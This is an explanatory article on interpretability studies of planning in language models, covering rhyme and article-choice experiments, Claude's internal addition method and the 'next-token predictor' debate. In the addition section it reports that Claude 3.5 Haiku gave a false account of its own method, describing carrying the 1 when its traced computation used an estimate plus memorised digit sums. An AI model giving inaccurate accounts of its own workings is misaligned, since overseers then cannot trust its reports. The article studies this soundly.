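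| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Patching at the line break changes the rhyme | A planning site only in Gemma-3-27B |

A possible explanation for these results is that most of these models keep the sound of the first line available but begin to prepare the rhyme only in the last few words of the second. Hanna and Ameisen found direct signs of such local planning in a small minority of couplets. In a line ending "in the night", for instance, a feature for "night" was active before the model reached that word. When they used such features to steer models partway through children's stories, the models sometimes added a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted to that word.

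The evidence from Claude was stronger in one respect, because the features at its line break represented "rabbit" and "habit", which weren't in the prompt, whereas a rhyme sound can be taken from the prompt. Maar and colleagues tried to steer open models between the endings "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". This changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. In both models, steering between sounds had a stronger effect. Gemma3 27B therefore comes closest to what Anthropic reported among the open models in these studies, though nobody has shown that it builds a whole line around one chosen word.

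### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer backward planning over a much shorter distance. They asked models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some idea of the noun that will follow. "Accountant" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model can't succeed by copying it.

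The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English. In the larger model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". When the researchers switched such features off, the correct "an" became less likely. When they multiplied them by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely. Amplifying random features did not help.

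The researchers also tested whether the "accountant" features have a built-in association with "an". When they amplified these features again while holding all other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. The effect therefore depends largely on later features, including ones that make the model output "a" or "an". This result doesn't rule out that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, but a second task makes that less plausible. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model must calculate that one dog remains in order to write "is" rather than "are". Small models calculated the number correctly but didn't use it to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

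Maar and colleagues found that steering affected which article the models used in all 23 models. When they steered a model at the end of a question from one answer to another, such as from "elephant" to "whale", it used "an" less and "a" more. The task was easier than the one the small Qwen models failed, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Each prompt began with two solved examples, one answered "a bicycle" and the other "an airplane", and the researchers had kept only nouns whose questions small models could usually answer. They also measured a shift in how often each article appeared, which can occur even if a model still often gets the article wrong.

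### What model size changes

Larger models generally did better on these tests. In the Qwen-3 family, forward planning improved before backward planning. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already had features for words like "accountant", but far fewer of them were active when the model wrongly chose "a". Amplifying those features often corrected the mistake, so these models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism.

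Size alone doesn't explain the results at the line break. Patching there changed the rhyme most of the time in Gemma-3-27B and never in the 12-billion-parameter version, but it had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger than either. Ma and Rui don't know which difference in design or training is responsible. Storing the sound again at the line break may be largely unnecessary when a model can look back at the rhyming word, so the absence of a planning site there doesn't show that a model can't plan.

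Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backward. During training, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. When a model learns from its own outputs, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to prepare for later words.

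Later training seems to make some difference. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of rhyme planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, which had learned only to predict text. In the coding study, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Nainani and colleagues found planning features in the base model too, and conclude that instruction training refines planning rather than creating it. The comparison is small, and the planning tasks may have been harder. Among the Qwen-3 models, instruction training improved the choice between "is" and "are" but slightly worsened the choice between "a" and "an".

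## Addition, and the argument over "mere next-token prediction"

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it does this and found that it combines an estimate with memorised facts. This differs from both the method schools teach and the one the model describes when asked. Both sides of the argument about "mere next-token predictors" can cite the result. One side can point out that the model works out the sum instead of reciting it, and the other that it relies on an estimate and memorised facts and explains its method wrongly.

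### How the model gets 95

The researchers used the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To see what each feature responded to, they ran 10,000 such prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted which ones activated the feature at the equals sign. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, for example, produces an evenly spaced grid of points.

The attribution graph for 36+59 has two main pathways. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, by combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues call the features that join two inputs in this way lookup-table features, because the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have.

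Neither pathway is enough by itself, but together they leave one plausible answer. The nearby numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. Once the last digit is known, an estimate that is off by less than 5 is always enough to identify the right number. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 because the estimate already covers the whole sum.

### What the model says it did

The researchers then asked the model for 36+59 in a chat and, after it answered 95, asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this chat and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the carrying method it described.

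Anthropic suggests that the model learns to add and to explain addition separately. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but nobody writes down how to add within a single forward pass, so it has to develop its own method for that. On this account, the model's false explanation is the usual answer to how one adds 36 and 59, rather than a lie.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder drew a stronger conclusion in the video *New Research Reveals How AI "Thinks" (It Doesn't)* (2025), which the blog post *Sabrina [sic] Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) quotes at length. She says Claude's explanation is just another text prediction, "completely disconnected" from what the model is doing. She infers that Claude has no self-awareness and is therefore nowhere near conscious.

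The blogger agrees that Claude isn't conscious but rejects this reason. In an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, children crawled about 10 metres and then described how they had moved. Four-year-olds are conscious, but they generally said they had moved both arms and then both legs, or the reverse, when they had actually alternated arms and legs. Jack Lindsey makes a similar point about arithmetic in Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, saying that perhaps people "don't really know how they do math in their heads either".

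The comparison with people counters the inference about consciousness, but it doesn't make the model's explanation more reliable. Asking a model how it reached an answer isn't enough to establish how it did. But "completely disconnected" is too strong as a general description, because in the same study's square-root problem the model's written steps matched its internal ones.

A later Anthropic finding might help explain the difference. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a small internal workspace in which Claude holds and manipulates ideas without writing them down, alongside a much larger amount of automatic computation. This is speculation, but if mental addition belongs to the automatic part, the model may have no access to it when it explains itself.

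### The same feature in a journal citation

Hossenfelder also describes the model as "free-associating numbers until the right one just sort of vibes into place". This is a poor description of the last-digit pathway, which is exact and which the model also uses in texts that contain no written sum. Her word "heuristic" is a fair description of the method, and Lindsey and colleagues use it too.

One of these texts is a list of scientific references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has to predict the year of publication, 1995. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active, apparently because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. Four other features from the simple sums also appear in the graph, and they combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

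The researchers tested this by replacing the feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9. Since 9 and 9 make 18, the predicted year should then end in 8, and the model changed its answer from 1995 to 1998. The model could hardly have memorised 1998 as the year of that volume. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

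The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to write "9", but other features detect that a multiplication follows and pass the 9 on to that step instead. How the model determines that a citation or a table calls for addition is still unknown.

These results complicate the common contrast between real algorithms and collections of tricks. In February 2025, a month before Anthropic's study, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed research on networks trained on board games and mazes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She found no strong evidence that language models form abstract models of the world, and some evidence that the game-playing networks relied on large "bags of heuristics". Claude's method of addition partly fits that description, but it uses only a few heuristics, they combine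 to give an exact answer, and at least one of them also works in settings that look nothing like arithmetic.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic has developed an AI brain scanner to understand how LLMs work* also presented the research as helping to explain why chatbots are "terrible with numbers". The addition experiment doesn't show why, since the model got this sum right. An estimate that was off by more than 5 would produce a wrong answer with the right last digit, which would be an interesting error to look for.

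### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

People who call a language model a mere next-token predictor may be referring to its training or its output. Developers train these models to predict the next token, then train them further in other ways, and the models produce their output one token at a time. No experiment on Claude's internal features could disprove either point, and Anthropic didn't design its experiments to do so.

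A third meaning is that the model, while choosing a token, computes nothing about later tokens. This claim doesn't follow from the other two, and it is the one the rhyme experiments test. If "rabbit" is active at the line break and changes the words that lead up to it, the claim is false for that poem. The addition problem and the Dallas question aren't evidence either way, because the model gives the answer immediately in both.

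Those two cases do bear on the word "mere", which usually implies that the prediction is shallow. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this view to "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. A correct answer to 36+59 doesn't rule out lookup, because a large model could easily memorise 10,000 sums. The evidence against lookup comes from the model's internal steps and from what happens when researchers change them.

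### Why next-token training can reward looking ahead

It may seem odd that a model trained only to predict the next token would ever prepare for later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, showed where the incentive comes from. Training adds up the model's errors at every position in a text and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The direction of that adjustment depends on

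∇*ℓ* = Σ(*i*) Σ(*j* ≥ *i*) ∂*ℓ*(*j*)/∂*θ*(*i*)

where *ℓ*(*j*) is the error in the prediction at position *j* and *θ*(*i*) stands for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*. When *j* equals *i*, the term rewards computation that helps with the very next token. When *j* is greater than *i*, it rewards computation at an earlier position that helps with a later prediction, which can draw on the earlier result through attention. So the training task concerns one token at a time, but the adjustments don't.

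Even so, information useful for later tokens may get there without any such reward. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even if it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not influence the computation at earlier ones. In their first task, which was artificial, the model read a series of random numbers and usually had only to repeat the current one, but sometimes had to add up the values of sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine as the number arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but it makes a later sum much easier. In the most extreme version,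 the model needed a sum only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines would never be used.

Ordinary models computed and stored the sines anyway. Their error was below 0.1 in every version, while the myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

The difference was much smaller on real text. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, an early OpenAI design, and compared it with two restricted versions.

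| Version of GPT-2 | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. That is small by current standards, so the study doesn't show how much pre-caching a model like Claude does.

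In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add another explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful in one place may also appear in places where it isn't useful.

Rofin and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, switching off features one at a time and comparing the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They then trained a simple decoder to predict later tokens from the model's activations. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to this decoder than features that mainly affected the next one. They conclude that look-ahead in language models "arises not from implicit planning" but from overlap in what the model needs at different positions.

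That seems a reasonable reading for a small model on ordinary text, and it agrees with the rhyme tests, in which the same model appeared to improvise. But the result is an average over many texts, and a model could plan when writing couplets without planning in most prose. The decoder is also a kind of probe, so it can't show what information the model uses.

How far ahead the useful information reaches seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on artificial grammars with models trained to find paths. In the grammar task, the computation before the first output token was mostly related to the next few tokens. In path finding, it was also informative about much later tokens, even in models trained only on next-token prediction. This is expected, because a wrong first step can make the destination unreachable.

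This removes an objection to the claim that models plan, but it doesn't show that they do. Storing information for later is also less than choosing a later word and writing towards it. Hanna and Ameisen expect ordinary training to do little to encourage this kind of planning.

### What people have made of the findings

Anthropic's summary calls the rhyme result "powerful evidence" that models "may think on much longer horizons" than one word. The description of a later Anthropic teaching video, *What happens when you talk to AI?*, omits the "may". It says an AI writes one word at a time, "but it doesn't think one word ...", which extends a result about some poems to AI models in general.

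News reports varied in the same way. Perrigo wrote in Time (*How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*) that the discovery contradicted the view, held "in at least some quarters", that AI models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". Kahn (2025) reported more carefully in Fortune (*Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*) that Claude learns some longer-range planning for "certain kinds of tasks", which is closer to the evidence. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who led the research, told Time that people who argue about whether models understand or merely autocomplete really want to ask about mechanisms but lack the language to do so.

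In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the writer Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion to Anthropic's without citing the rhyme or addition results. He mainly argues that critics confuse the process that shaped a mind with what the mind does. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and according to one influential theory the brain learns by predicting its next sensations, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction or predicting sensations.

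Alexander's example from inside a model comes from another Anthropic study, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line with spiral-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating these patterns. Since a line break is a token, this is literally next-token prediction. The example therefore shows that the computation behind one token can be elaborate, but not that the model plans beyond that token.

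The argument about levels is a good reply to anyone who infers shallow computation from the training task alone. But it can't show what the computation is like, and the addition result is a problem for Alexander's account of it. He writes that at the level of thought, both humans and AIs do "good, normal thinking", and gives carrying the one as an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry the one when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, although its explanation of the sum includes that step.

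In a July 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell hopes that research on the internals of models will reveal what they can and can't do, but doesn't think anybody has "really figured out exactly how to do this the right way yet". Mitchell also complains that AI researchers rarely replicate each other's experiments. Neither remark is about the Claude study in particular, but the complaint about replication applies to the couplet results.

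### From a rhyme to planning in general

Joshua Batson told VentureBeat that planning of this kind is "probably happening all over the place". Choosing "an" before "accountant" gives some support for this, but only for planning one word ahead. Couplets are an unusually good place to find a plan because the first line fixes the sound, the second line is short, and the position of the rhyme is roughly predictable, while most writing has no such target. Even in couplets, the researchers found planned words in only about half of their poems, and the tests on open models gave mixed results.

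Planning the last word of a line is also very different from planning a long piece of work. Current models can do such work. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). But reasoning models write long passages of text before they answer, and a model can write a plan in that text and read it back later. Its success on a long problem therefore doesn't show how far ahead it plans within a single forward pass, and weak planning within a pass needn't prevent it from completing long tasks.

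This also limits the argument that a language model can't really reason because its architecture doesn't give harder problems the extra processing they should need. Wu and colleagues note that a model spends a fixed amount of processing on each token. That does limit what it can do before it writes anything, and the poor scores on four-step questions asked without written reasoning fit that limit. But a model that can write thousands of tokens can spend more of them on harder problems.

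Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that the intermediate text models write is reasoning at all. In Quanta's article, which is about reasoning models and not the Claude study, Kambhampati proposes that these models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. In 2025, Kambhampati's lab found that replacing a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text did not worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task.

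That finding, like the model's false account of carrying the 1, is a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a record of what happened inside the model. Whether "approximate retrieval" also describes the internal steps is harder to say. The model could not have produced 1998 for volume 36 of *Polymer* by retrieving a stored citation. It could have retrieved "9 plus 9 ends in 8" and used that in a calculation, but people also retrieve such facts when they add.
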